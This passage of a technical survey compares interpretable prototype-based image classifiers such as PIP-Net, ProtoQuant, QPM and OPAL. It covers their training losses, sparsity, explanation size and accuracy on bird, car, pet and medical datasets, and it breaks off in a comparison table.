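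Empty slots could explain the low figure if about 1,430 of the 1,960 slots were empty. The published paper allows each class "at most 10" prototypes, and its test rule leaves a slot empty if no prototype has a probability above 0.5. The supplement's histogram of slot probabilities peaks at 0 and 1, but this doesn't rule out empty slots, because a slot that never settled on one prototype would have many probabilities of about 0.005, which look like zeros. However, an earlier version of the paper describes a different rule, which always keeps the most probable prototype and so can't leave a slot empty, and it reports the same 2.73. Duplicates within a class could also lower the average, but only if the orthogonality loss had largely failed to prevent them.

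Other results in the paper suggest that classes use more than three prototypes. The two warblers have seven each. In the Ford example, if 3.63 points is the largest single contribution, the missing 11.71 points must come from at least four more prototypes. Accuracy also keeps rising until there are ten slots per class, which would be strange if most stayed empty. The figure of 2.73 may therefore be a mistake or an average of something else. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of unused slots or explains how the average was calculated.

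## PIP-Net: sparse weights between prototypes and classes

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, needs only an upper limit on the number of prototypes before training, whereas ProtoPool needs a fixed pool size and number of slots per class. Every class starts connected to every prototype, and training removes nearly all of these connections. The most accurate version for CUB keeps 495 prototypes, more than twice as many as ProtoPool, but a typical prediction uses only about ten of them, and about four count towards the predicted species.

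### From patches to class scores

ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool store each prototype as a vector and compare it with the patches of a photograph. PIP-Net has no prototype vectors. Its prototypes are the output channels of the backbone, of which ConvNeXt-tiny has 768 and ResNet-50 has 2,048. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each patch, the backbone produces one number per channel, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. Each one is the probability that the patch shows that prototype.
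2. For each prototype, the model takes the highest probability over all patches. This presence score, PIP-Net's version of an activation, lies between 0 and 1.
3. For each class, the model multiplies the presence scores by the class's weights and adds up the results. Weights can be zero or positive, but never negative.

A toy model has four prototypes, for a black face, a red wing, a leaf and the sky, and is given a photograph with three patches. The cardinal class has a weight of 5 for the black face and 3 for the red wing, the gray catbird class has a weight of 4 for the leaf, and no class has a weight for the sky.

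| | Black face | Red wing | Leaf | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Patch 2 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Patch 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Presence score | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The cardinal scores 5 × 0.96 + 3 × 0.90 = 7.5. The catbird scores zero because PIP-Net ignores presence scores below 0.1 when it classifies a new photograph. The sky is clearly present but adds nothing to any class's score.

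Nauta and colleagues wanted presence scores that don't influence one another, so that an object in one corner of a photograph doesn't change what the model finds elsewhere. Soria and colleagues describe PIP-Net's prototypes as scoring independently, with a softmax normalising the result. The softmax achieves independence only in part, because prototypes still compete within a patch, though not across patches. If a patch shows both an eye and the base of a beak, the scores of the two prototypes can't add up to more than 1.

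PIP-Net also uses a finer grid than ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues changed the last layers of the backbone to produce 26 by 26 patches with ConvNeXt and 28 by 28 with ResNet-50, instead of 7 by 7. They still display each patch as a 32 by 32 pixel square, so neighbouring patches overlap.

PIP-Net has no prototype vectors to project onto training patches, so users see the ten patches with the highest presence scores for a prototype. These patches are examples of what the channel responds to, whereas a projected prototype in ProtoPNet is identical to the patch shown. For a rare prototype, fewer than ten patches may match well, and the rest of the ten are weaker matches.

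### Learning prototypes before classes

ProtoPNet's cluster loss pulls patches of the same class towards the same prototypes even if they look different, so one prototype can represent two different things, such as a sun and a dog in a toy example by Nauta and colleagues. PIP-Net therefore first learns its prototypes for ten epochs without class labels.

In this stage, the model receives two versions of every photograph. The training procedure rotates, shears or shifts the photograph once, then makes two copies, randomly changes the colours, brightness or sharpness of each, and crops each very slightly. A given position in the grid therefore shows roughly the same part in both copies, and a person would consider the two patches similar.

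If z′ and z″ are the lists of probabilities for the same patch in the two copies, the *alignment loss* is

−average of log(z′ · z″)

where the average runs over all patches and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This loss prevents the model from assigning the same part to different prototypes when only the lighting changes. It also discourages indecision. If both copies of a patch have a probability of 0.5 for each of two prototypes, the lists are identical, but their product is only 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.20. It reaches zero only if both copies put all their probability on the same prototype.

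A model could satisfy the alignment loss by assigning every patch of every photograph to a single prototype. The *tanh loss* prevents this. If S is the sum of a prototype's presence scores over a batch of training photographs, the loss is

−average of log(tanh(S) + ε)

where the average runs over all prototypes and ε is a small constant. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens quickly. A prototype with S = 0.01 contributes 4.6 to the average, one with S = 1 contributes 0.27, and one with S = 3 only 0.005. The loss thus penalises prototypes that are missing from the whole batch but hardly distinguishes between one that appears in three photographs and one that appears in fifty. Nauta and colleagues chose this shape because some prototypes, such as sky, naturally occur more often than others.

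Both losses still apply in the second stage, when the model also learns to classify. The tanh loss applies to all channels, including those that no longer have a weight for any class, so those channels continue to respond to something in the photographs.

### How training removes weights

The classification layer's weights start close to 1 for every pair of prototype and class, which gives 153,600 connections for CUB with ConvNeXt. The second training stage lasts 60 epochs. Only the classification weights change in the first three epochs, and then training includes the backbone too.

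An ordinary classifier applies a softmax directly to the class scores. Nauta and colleagues argue that training then does too little to remove superfluous weights. Suppose three classes have scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, and the second is correct. A softmax gives them probabilities of 0.005, 0.983 and 0.012. The correct class already has a probability close to 1, so lowering the other two scores would barely reduce the loss.

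During training, PIP-Net therefore first replaces each score s by

log(s² + 1)

where s is the weighted sum of presence scores for that class, written pω in the paper. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, which undoes the logarithm. The probability of a class is then simply

(s² + 1) / Σ (sⱼ² + 1)

where the sum runs over all classes. For the three scores above, s² + 1 is 2.44, 43.25 and 5.41, and the probabilities are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.11. The loss for this photograph is 0.167 instead of 0.017.

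The table compares how fast the loss falls as one of the scores changes, per point of score:

| Small change | Ordinary softmax | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the correct class's score (6.5) | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| Lower the first class's score (1.2) | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Lower the third class's score (2.1) | 0.012 | 0.082 |

With an ordinary softmax, raising the correct score always helps at least as much as lowering any single wrong one. An increase from 6.5 to 7.0 is enough to bring the correct class to 99%. With PIP-Net's formula, the correct score would have to rise to 27.9, and lowering the wrong scores works faster. Those scores are made up of presence scores times weights, so the easiest way to lower them is to shrink the weights of prototypes that aren't needed to recognize those classes. A weight from "leaf" to the catbird remains only if it helps more on photos of catbirds than it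 hurts on photos of other birds among leaves.

With 200 species, training also rewards large weights on the few prototypes that identify a species reliably, because a class with a score of zero still adds 1 to the sum. If all 199 other species score zero, the correct one needs a score of about 61 to reach a probability of 95%.

The formula alone doesn't produce weights of exactly zero, because the pressure to lower a wrong score is proportional to the score and so fades as the score approaches zero. A separate rule sets every weight below 0.001 to zero.

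The trained model classifies new photographs using the plain weighted sum, without the logarithm, so users can add up the evidence by hand. This can't change the prediction, because log(s² + 1) increases with s for all positive scores.

In *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues explain why they did not use an existing method for sparse networks. Such methods often require the user to fix the share of zero weights in advance, although the achievable share depends on the dataset. Many also prune after training, and pruning only the connections would freeze the prototypes instead of adapting them to a sparse layer. ProtoPNet's pruning rule and ProtoPShare's merging both have this second drawback. Nauta and colleagues found their own mechanism most effective but give no figures for the alternatives. Most of the weights become zero within a few epochs, which they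 attribute to the pretraining.

### Accuracy and number of prototypes

Besides CUB and Stanford Cars, Nauta and colleagues used Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Dataset and backbone | Accuracy | Global size | Local size, all classes | Local size, predicted class | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 4 | 99.3% |
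| CUB, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 5 | 99.7% |
| Cars, ConvNeXt | 88.2% | 515 | 9 | 4 | 99.4% |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 669 | 11 | 4 | 99.8% |
| Pets, ConvNeXt | 92.0% | 172 | 4 | 2 | 99.4% |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 346 | 8 | 5 | 99.5% |

PIP-Net's strength is its small local size. To see why the model chose a species, a user has to check about four prototypes, compared with ten in ProtoPNet. The evidence for all 200 species together involves only about ten prototypes. However, Schlinge and colleagues later measured considerably larger local sizes.

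With ResNet-50, PIP-Net has more than three times as many prototypes as ProtoTree but is only about as accurate on CUB and Cars. ProtoPool also has fewer than a third as many prototypes as PIP-Net, and it is 3.5 points more accurate on CUB and 2.4 points more accurate on Cars. Going by prototype count alone, an auditor who wants to inspect the whole model would therefore be better off with either of the older designs.

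ConvNeXt improves accuracy by 1.7 to 3.5 points and reduces the number of prototypes by 23% to 50%. Part of this reduction may occur because ConvNeXt starts with 768 channels instead of 2,048.

PIP-Net also works on images that are not fine-grained. PartImageNet has 158 classes from the general collection ImageNet, with object parts marked. PIP-Net with ConvNeXt reached 85% accuracy there using 262 prototypes, while an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%. This six-point gap is larger than the one Chen and colleagues found between ProtoPNet and its black boxes on birds or cars. Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net further for this dataset, so tuning might narrow the gap.

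These results also bear on whether the number of prototypes must grow with the number of classes, which the ProtoPool experiments left open. With ConvNeXt, PIP-Net keeps 4.6 prototypes per class on Pets, 2.5 on CUB, 2.6 on Cars and 1.7 on PartImageNet. PartImageNet has more than four times as many classes as Pets, but PIP-Net uses only about one and a half times as many prototypes for it. This suggests that the number of prototypes doesn't grow in strict proportion to the number of classes, unlike in ProtoPNet, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. A ConvNeXt backbone with 768 channels also limits PIP-Net to at most 768 prototypes, however many classes there are, unless the developer adds a layer.

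### What a sparsity of 99.3% amounts to

Nauta and colleagues list sparsity ratios above 99% among PIP-Net's contributions. The ratio becomes easier to interpret when converted into a number of weights. The classification layer for CUB with ConvNeXt has 768 × 200 = 153,600 weights, and 0.7% of them is about 1,075. Each species therefore has a positive weight for about five prototypes, of which four typically appear in a photograph. The same conversion for all six models gives:

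| Dataset and backbone | Weights in the layer | Non-zero weights | Per class | Classes per prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ConvNeXt | 153,600 | 1,075 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 409,600 | 1,229 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Cars, ConvNeXt | 150,528 | 903 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 401,408 | 803 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Pets, ConvNeXt | 28,416 | 170 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 75,776 | 379 | 10.2 | 1.1 |

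The published ratios have only one decimal place, so the counts are approximate. For CUB with ResNet-50, anything from 1,024 to 1,434 non-zero weights would give a ratio that rounds to 99.7%.

PIP-Net allows classes to share prototypes, but the last column shows that they often don't. On Pets, almost every prototype is used for only one breed. On CUB with ConvNeXt, each prototype is used for about two species on average, compared with about ten in ProtoPool if all its slots are full.

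One possible reason is the tanh loss, which penalises a prototype in every batch where its part does not appear. Second-stage batches have 64 photographs, so a part found in only one of 200 species appears in at most about 27% of batches. Parts shared by several species can appear in more batches, so their prototypes are penalised less often. With 37 breeds, a part unique to one breed can appear in 83% of batches, so the loss favours shared parts less.

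The conversion also reveals a weakness of the ratio. If each class has n non-zero weights on average and the layer has D prototypes, then

sparsity = 1 − n/D

where D includes prototypes without a weight for any class. On CUB, the ResNet-50 model has a higher sparsity than the ConvNeXt model (99.7% against 99.3%), yet it has more prototypes, larger explanations and probably more non-zero weights. Its ratio is higher because it started with 2,048 channels. If one deleted the 273 unused channels of the ConvNeXt model, which would change no class score, its sparsity would drop from 99.3% to 98.9%.

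On CUB, a ProtoPNet with purely class-specific prototypes has a sparsity of 99.5% by construction. This is higher than PIP-Net's 99.3%, even though the ProtoPNet has four times as many prototypes and nearly twice as many non-zero weights.

Measurements on trained models support this. Schlinge and colleagues found almost identical sparsity ratios for ProtoPNet and PIP-Net (see the first section). Meinert and colleagues compared PIP-Net with their own ProtoMask, which cuts a photograph into segments and matches them with ten class-specific prototypes per class. On CUB, ProtoMask had 2,000 prototypes and a sparsity of 99.47%, while PIP-Net had a lower sparsity, 99.06%, with about half as many prototypes (1,029). If PIP-Net's sparsity is calculated over all 2,048 channels, it had about 19 non-zero weights per species, far more than in the original experiments, while ProtoMask had about 11. When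 Meinert and colleagues trained PIP-Net on uncropped photographs, it kept 575 prototypes and about 5.5 weights per species, so these numbers depend heavily on the training set-up.

Datasets with few classes show the opposite combination of a small model and a low ratio. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained a slightly earlier version of the model on four medical datasets with two classes each:

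| Images | Accuracy | Global size | Local size, all classes | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 94.1% | 119 | 13.8 | 92.3% |
| Bones (various) | 82.1% | 75 | 7.6 | 95.1% |
| Hips | 94.0% | 99 | 7.4 | 93.6% |
| Ankles | 77.3% | 29 | 2.5 | 98.1% |

All four models are much smaller than the one for birds, but their sparsity is lower. With two classes and 768 channels, the layer has 1,536 weights, and the sparsity ratios correspond to about 118, 75, 98 and 29 non-zero weights. These counts nearly equal the numbers of prototypes, so each prototype has a non-zero weight for only one class. For these models, the sparsity ratio therefore adds no information beyond the global size.

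The number of non-zero weights per class would be a better statistic for comparing models. It shows users how many prototypes can count towards a prediction, and it does not depend on unused channels or directly on the number of classes.

### Editing the weights by hand

A layer with so few positive weights is also easy to change. The skin dataset is known to be flawed because half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured calibration patch, and none of those of malignant lesions do. A model can therefore learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

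Nauta and colleagues found 43 prototypes related to these coloured patches. To test whether the model relied on them, they pasted coloured patches into photographs of malignant lesions. The share that the model correctly classified as malignant fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. They then set the weights of all those prototypes to zero, without retraining the model. Accuracy on the altered photographs rose to 65.7%, while accuracy on the full test set fell only from 94.1% to 93.5%.

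The edit also made explanations shorter. For benign lesions with a coloured patch, the average local size dropped from 13.6 to 2.6, and the model still classified 99.9% of them correctly. It had already learned enough other evidence to identify these lesions as benign without relying on the patch.

Nauta and colleagues identified the prototypes using existing outlines of the coloured patches. They point out that a person could also have done this by eye, since there were only 119 prototypes.

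### Unfamiliar images

Unlike ProtoTree, PIP-Net can abstain by giving every class a score close to zero. The training formula keeps a zero score at zero, since log(0² + 1) is 0. Nauta and colleagues rejected the usual normalisation layers partly because these layers would make a zero score nonzero.

An unfamiliar image can score zero even though the softmax makes the probabilities of every patch sum to 1. The probability can spread so thinly over many prototypes that none reaches 0.1, or it can go to prototypes without a weight for any class, like the sky in the toy example. In the medical models, these unused prototypes include ones for text markers, tags and background. They are useful because if every prototype had a positive weight for some class, any confidently assigned patch would count as evidence for a class.

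To measure how well this works, Nauta and colleagues set a threshold for each class so that the model accepts 95% of the test images from its own dataset. They then counted how many images from other datasets the model also accepts:

| Model trained on | Accepts pets | Accepts birds | Accepts cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| CUB | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

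The models reject most unfamiliar images, but the bird classifier still accepts about one in twelve photographs of cats and dogs as a bird. The thresholds also reject 5% of the images that the model should accept. Low scores can be informative. For example, a model trained on pets gave a water buffalo a low but non-zero score because it resembles a black dog. Since the class scores don't have to sum to 1, a photograph of two breeds can produce high scores for both.

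In the hip X-ray model, 20 of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture responded only to a particular view that hospitals take of immobile patients in the emergency room. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture. After Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, the model gave both classes a score of zero for about half of the images with that view. It had evidently been relying on the view alone for those patients. Abstaining is safer than guessing in these cases, but it leaves the doctor without an answer.

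### Absent and repeated parts

Because no weight is negative, an explanation can never show the absence of a part as evidence for a class, even when that absence decides the prediction. Suppose two species have the same body, but only one has a white wing bar. The plain species has a weight of 3 for the body, and the barred species has a weight of 2 for the body and 2 for the bar. If every visible part has a presence score of 1, a plain bird scores 3 for the plain species and 2 for the barred one, while a barred bird scores 3 and 4, so the model classifies both correctly. But the explanation for the plain bird's class shows only the body as evidence, not the missing bar.

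Because of the same restriction, PIP-Net needs visible evidence even for classes defined by an absence, such as "no fracture". In the ankle model, one of the most important prototypes for "no fracture" shows the joint where the two bones of the lower leg meet the foot. Nauta and colleagues consider this reasonable because a common type of fracture usually ends at this joint, and a doctor would check that the joint is intact.

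Like ProtoPNet, PIP-Net can't count repeated parts, so a lorry with three visible wheels and a car with two can have the same score for "wheel". Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be unsuitable where classes differ only in the number of parts. Adding up the probabilities over all patches, instead of taking the maximum, would not easily fix this, because PIP-Net's patches overlap heavily and a single wheel could count several times.

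## ProtoQuant and OPAL: limiting the prototypes each class may use

PIP-Net learns during training how many prototypes each class uses. The models in this section instead set a limit, usually between one and ten per class. How low the limit can go without a large loss of accuracy depends mostly on whether the model can adapt to it. When ProtoQuant keeps only the ten strongest prototypes of each bird species, its accuracy on CUB falls from 87.8% to 67.2%, but a finetuned version with ten per species reaches 86.1%. QPM and OPAL, which adapt the whole network to the limit, reach about 85% with five per species.

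### A codebook on a frozen backbone

ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, gives a finished image classifier a new final stage. The backbone stays frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, which nearly halves the time per round of training. The procedure has three steps:

1. Learn a list of vectors, the codebook. Its entries, called codes, are the prototypes. Training assigns each patch to the code at the smallest angle to it and moves that code towards the patch. This step ignores the class labels. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has ten codes per class.
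2. Replace the classifier's last layer with one that scores images as PIP-Net does, except that the softmax starts from the angles between a patch and the codes.
3. For each class, keep the K largest weights and set the others to zero. Then delete all codes that no class uses.

The published softmax formula multiplies the cosine similarity between patch and code by 0.1, but it should probably divide by 0.1 instead. Suppose a patch has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one code and 0 with 2,999 others. Dividing gives the matching code a probability of 73%, while multiplying gives it 0.04%. Only division fits the paper's remark that smaller values of this constant make the choice sharper.

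Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data. Each code ends up near the centre of its patches, but it need not coincide with any real patch because there is no projection step. As in PIP-Net, users see the patches that best match each code.

### Ten codes per class

The central experiment uses a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone and starts with 3,000 codes for the 200 species in CUB:

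| Codes allowed per class (K) | Frozen: accuracy | Frozen: codes left | Finetuned: accuracy | Finetuned: codes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.76% | 3,000 | – | – |
| 50 | 85.12% | 2,724 | – | – |
| 30 | 82.78% | 2,323 | – | – |
| 20 | 77.48% | 1,954 | – | – |
| 10 | 67.21% | 1,286 | 86.07% | 1,498 |
| 8 | 62.72% | 1,111 | 84.78% | 1,260 |
| 5 | 56.14% | 786 | 78.24% | 786 |
| 1 | 31.26% | 185 | 42.03% | 182 |

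With ten codes per class, the frozen model loses 20.6 points and the finetuned one only 1.7. Janusz and colleagues conclude that a frozen backbone spreads the information needed to recognise a class over many prototypes, and that finetuning concentrates it in a few.

This is plausible, but the two versions differ in more than one way. In the frozen model, the remaining weights keep their old values, which were trained to work with many others. For ProtoPNet, retraining only the last layer after pruning recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The ProtoQuant experiment doesn't test retraining the last layer alone, so some of the 18.9-point gap between the two versions may come from new weights. The paper also doesn't state whether finetuning changes the backbone or only the codes. The finetuned model also has 212 more codes at K = 10. Finetuning can't bring back deleted codes, so the two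 versions must have had different weights before pruning.

The codebook may also contribute to the spread. The first step ignores classes, so it could assign a cardinal's head to one code when it faces left and another when it faces right. The cardinal class would then need both codes to recognise one part, so a limit of ten codes would cover fewer than ten parts.

The total number of codes matters much less than the number each class may use. In a separate experiment without a limit per class, a codebook of 500 codes gave 86.0% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the frozen model with 786 codes and a limit of five per class. Accuracy rose to 87.7% with 4,000 codes and then stayed between 87.4% and 87.8% up to 128,000. The training photographs contain about 294,000 patches, so the largest codebook has a code for every two or three patches. An auditor could therefore choose a small codebook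 and lose little accuracy, but each class might still use hundreds of codes.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ProtoQuant reaches 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large and 77.9% with ResNet-50. Janusz and colleagues don't give the codebook size for these models. Their rule of thumb would give 10,000 prototypes, as many as a ProtoPNet with ten per class. They also don't test a per-class prototype limit on ImageNet.

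ProtoQuant mainly aims for stability, meaning that a change elsewhere in the photograph should not alter which prototypes respond. In a benchmark that alters only pixels outside the region a prototype highlights, ProtoQuant's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.2%, while ProtoPool's fell from 80.8% to 76.0% and ProtoPNet's from 76.4% to 68.2%. ProtoQuant's starting accuracy is well above that of the finetuned model, so the benchmark probably tested the full codebook. It is unclear whether the version with ten codes per class is equally stable.

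### Five features per class

Two models without stored prototypes, *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) and *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), provide a cleaner test of what finetuning adds. Both use a small number of backbone channels directly as features and show each feature to users as a heat map over the photograph. A feature's activation is the average over all patches, not the maximum, so a feature that responds to a large area counts for more.

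Both models use about five features per class, a limit based on 1956 research on how many items people can consider at once. Neither paper tests this limit with users, and Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge in the Q-SENN paper that measuring interpretability would require user experiments.

Q-SENN starts from an ordinary classifier and selects 50 of the 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50. It then fits a sparse classification layer and, for 200 species, keeps only the 1,000 largest weights. It gives all of these the same size, so a feature counts for a class, against it or not at all. It then finetunes the backbone with this layer fixed, and repeats the fitting and finetuning. The number of features varies between species, with an average of five.

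QPM replaces the sparse fit with an optimisation problem that selects the features and assigns them to classes at the same time. It maximises

(correlation of features with their classes) − (similarity among selected features) + (bonus for localised features)

The solution must contain 50 features and assign exactly five to each class, with no two classes getting the same five. All weights are 0 or 1, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. Fifty features allow 2.1 million sets of five, more than enough for any of these datasets. After solving the problem, QPM finetunes the network once with the assignment fixed.

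This makes classes easy to compare. In one trained model, the shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird share four features, so only the fifth can separate them, which for the bronzed cowbird responds to the red eye. A user could predict from the assignment that the model may confuse the two species if the eye is hidden.

The QPM paper compares both models with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with a sparse layer on a finished network without further finetuning:

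| Model | Features in total | Features per class | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer, no finetuning | 807 to 1,627 | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

The method in the second row refits the remaining weights to the limit, a control that ProtoQuant lacks. The model still loses 8.6 points on CUB and 18.1 on ImageNet, while QPM loses only 1.5 and 1.9 points with at most a sixteenth as many features. Refitting the weights is therefore not enough, and the features have to adapt too.

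Increasing the total number of features improves accuracy slightly. With five features per class, Q-SENN's accuracy on CUB rises from 84.7% with 50 features in total to 86.4% with 202. The same table in the QPM paper lists 12 features per class for PIP-Net on CUB, but that is PIP-Net's local size for all classes. PIP-Net also uses about five for the predicted class, so QPM's advantage in size is its total of 50 features, compared with 731 for PIP-Net.

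Giving every class the same number of features evidently does little harm, although it seems natural to give difficult classes more. When Norrenbrock and colleagues let the number vary between classes, requiring only an average of five, QPM's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.3% on CUB and hardly changed on Cars. The uneven version also needed an extra constant for each class to compensate for the different numbers of features. These results don't rule out a better way of distributing features.

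A tight limit can improve accuracy when the training data are misleading. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which each species appears against one type of background in training and against random backgrounds in testing. Q-SENN reaches 67.3% accuracy on it, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that a model with few features has too few to learn all the backgrounds. Sparsity alone is not enough, since the sparse layer without finetuning reaches only 36.0%.

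### Which part of the network has to adapt

How widely a backbone spreads information also depends on its earlier training. The PyTorch library offers two sets of pretrained weights for ResNet-50. A sparse layer reaches 58% accuracy on ImageNet with the older set, using 4.7 features per class, and 66% with the newer set, using only 1.1. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose the older set for their models because the newer features already detect whole classes. Explaining that a photograph shows a Rottweiler because the Rottweiler feature is active would be short but useless.

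*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applies QPM's limit of five features per class to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without class labels. The method keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a small network to convert the patch vectors into new features, from which QPM selects 50. It is more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen backbone. ProtoQuant's collapse at ten codes therefore doesn't rule out short explanations from frozen backbones, which may only need a trainable layer to rearrange the information before the limit applies.

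### Features with several meanings

QPM keeps its total at 50 features even for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so each feature serves 100 classes on average. It is hard to think of one visual part that 100 classes share. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) examined how many distinct concepts each feature combines. For every feature, they recorded which units inside the network were active on training photographs of its classes, then grouped the photographs by these patterns, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups.

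On average, a feature combined 2.6 concepts on CUB, 2.4 on Cars and 4.9 on ImageNet, so the 50 features represent about 130 concepts on CUB and 250 on ImageNet. Someone auditing the whole model therefore has more than 50 concepts to understand, although from CUB to ImageNet the number of concepts only doubles while the number of classes grows fivefold. These figures depend on how the photographs are grouped. When Norrenbrock and colleagues tried other groupings on CUB, the average ranged from 2.4 to 6.9.

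There is good evidence that the mixture is real. In a model trained on birds and cars together, some features served both bird species and car models, and the grouping separated birds from cars perfectly without using dataset labels. Splitting the features also made the model more useful. On ImageNet, it shrank the sets of possible classes the model outputs to 66% of their former size, when the sets must contain the right class 88% of the time.

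### OPAL: separate prototypes for every class

OPAL, by Carretero and colleagues, limits each class's prototypes from the start of training. Each prototype is an output channel permanently assigned to one class, so classes cannot share prototypes. The activations come from a softmax within each patch, as in PIP-Net.

OPAL has no learned classification layer. It scales the list of activations to length 1 and measures its distance to a fixed vector for each class. With m prototypes per class, this vector has the value 1/√m for the class's own prototypes and 0 for all others. The squared distance is

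2 − 2 × (sum of the class's activations) / (√m × length of the list before scaling)

Everything except the sum is the same for all classes, so OPAL simply predicts the class whose m activations have the largest total.

Training favours models that use all m prototypes. For a given combined length of the class's activations, the photograph is most similar to the class vector when all m activations are equal. If only one of five is active, the similarity is 45% of the maximum. The softmax makes prototypes compete within each patch, so they peak in different places. On CUB, the five prototypes of a class peak at 4.9 different patches on average. Without the softmax, they peak at only 1.9, so the five would in practice act as about two.

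Carretero and colleagues trained OPAL with four different limits, using ConvNeXt-Tiny:

| Prototypes per class | Total on CUB | CUB | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 85.2% | 89.6% | 93.1% | 86.4% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 84.5% | 90.2% | 92.6% | 86.5% | 95.3% | 89.8% |

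Most of the accuracy gain comes from going from one prototype per class to three. On CUB, three are only 0.4 points less accurate than five. On Pets, one prototype per breed works as well as any larger number, so the whole model needs only 37. But a single prototype has to detect the breed by itself, so the explanation shows where in the image the evidence is without separating it into parts.

Going from five to ten prototypes lowers the average by half a point, whereas ProtoPNet with VGG16 gained almost four points on CUB from the same change. In the example images, most of the ten prototypes still show informative regions, but a few land on areas with little meaning, and some on background. Carretero and colleagues suggest that each class has only a limited number of distinctive regions. The training objective probably adds to the problem, because it rewards ten equally active prototypes,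 which need ten different patches out of 49, and once the useful parts are taken, background remains. The evidence for this drift is a set of example images, with no count of the prototypes affected.

OPAL gives every class the same number of prototypes and does not share prototypes between classes, which Carretero and colleagues name as limitations. Its total therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes, though at half of ProtoPNet's rate if each class has five prototypes. On ImageNet, OPAL reaches 76.1% accuracy with 5,000 prototypes.

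## Comparing accuracy and explanation size on equal terms

When the backbone and its pretraining are the same, a model with about 200 prototypes is 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the best model with about 2,000. This difference can be hard to see in published comparisons, because some of them mix backbones and pretraining data, and one lists the score of five combined models as that of a single model.

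### Matched results

The table groups published accuracies by dataset, backbone and pretraining data. The last column gives the difference from a black box with the same backbone.

| Dataset, backbone, pretraining | Model | Prototypes | Accuracy | Black box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-34, ImageNet | TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7% | at most 82.7% | 0 or better |
| | ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% | | −2.4 or better |
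| | ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% | | −3.2 or better |
| | ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | | −8.0 or better |
| CUB, ResNet-152, ImageNet | TesNet | 2,000 | 82.8% | 81.5% | +1.3 |
| | ProtoPool | 202 | 81.5% | | 0.0 |
| | ProtoPNet | 1,734 | 78.6% | | −2.9 |
| | ProtoPShare | 1,000 | 73.6% | | −7.9 |
| CUB, ResNet-50, iNaturalist | ProtoPNeXt | 253 | 86.2% | unclear | – |
| | ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5% | | – |
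| | ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2% | | – |
| | PIP-Net | 731 | 82.0% | | – |
| CUB, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet | ProtoQuant, finetuned | 1,498 | 86.1% | 88.4% | −2.3 |
| | OPAL | 1,000 | 85.6% | | −2.8 |
| | PIP-Net | 495 | 84.3% | | −4.1 |
| Cars, ResNet-34, ImageNet | TesNet | 1,960 | 92.6% | – | – |
| | ProtoPool | 195 | 89.3% | | – |
| | ProtoPShare | 480 | 86.4% | | – |
| | ProtoPNet | 1,960 | 86.1% | | – |
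| Cars, ResNet-50, ImageNet | ProtoPool | 195 | 88.9% | 89.0% | −0.1 |
| | ProtoTree | 195 | 86.6% | | −2.4 |
| | PIP-Net | 669 | 86.5% | | −2.5 |
| Cars, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet | OPAL | 980 | 90.3% | 92.4% | −2.1 |
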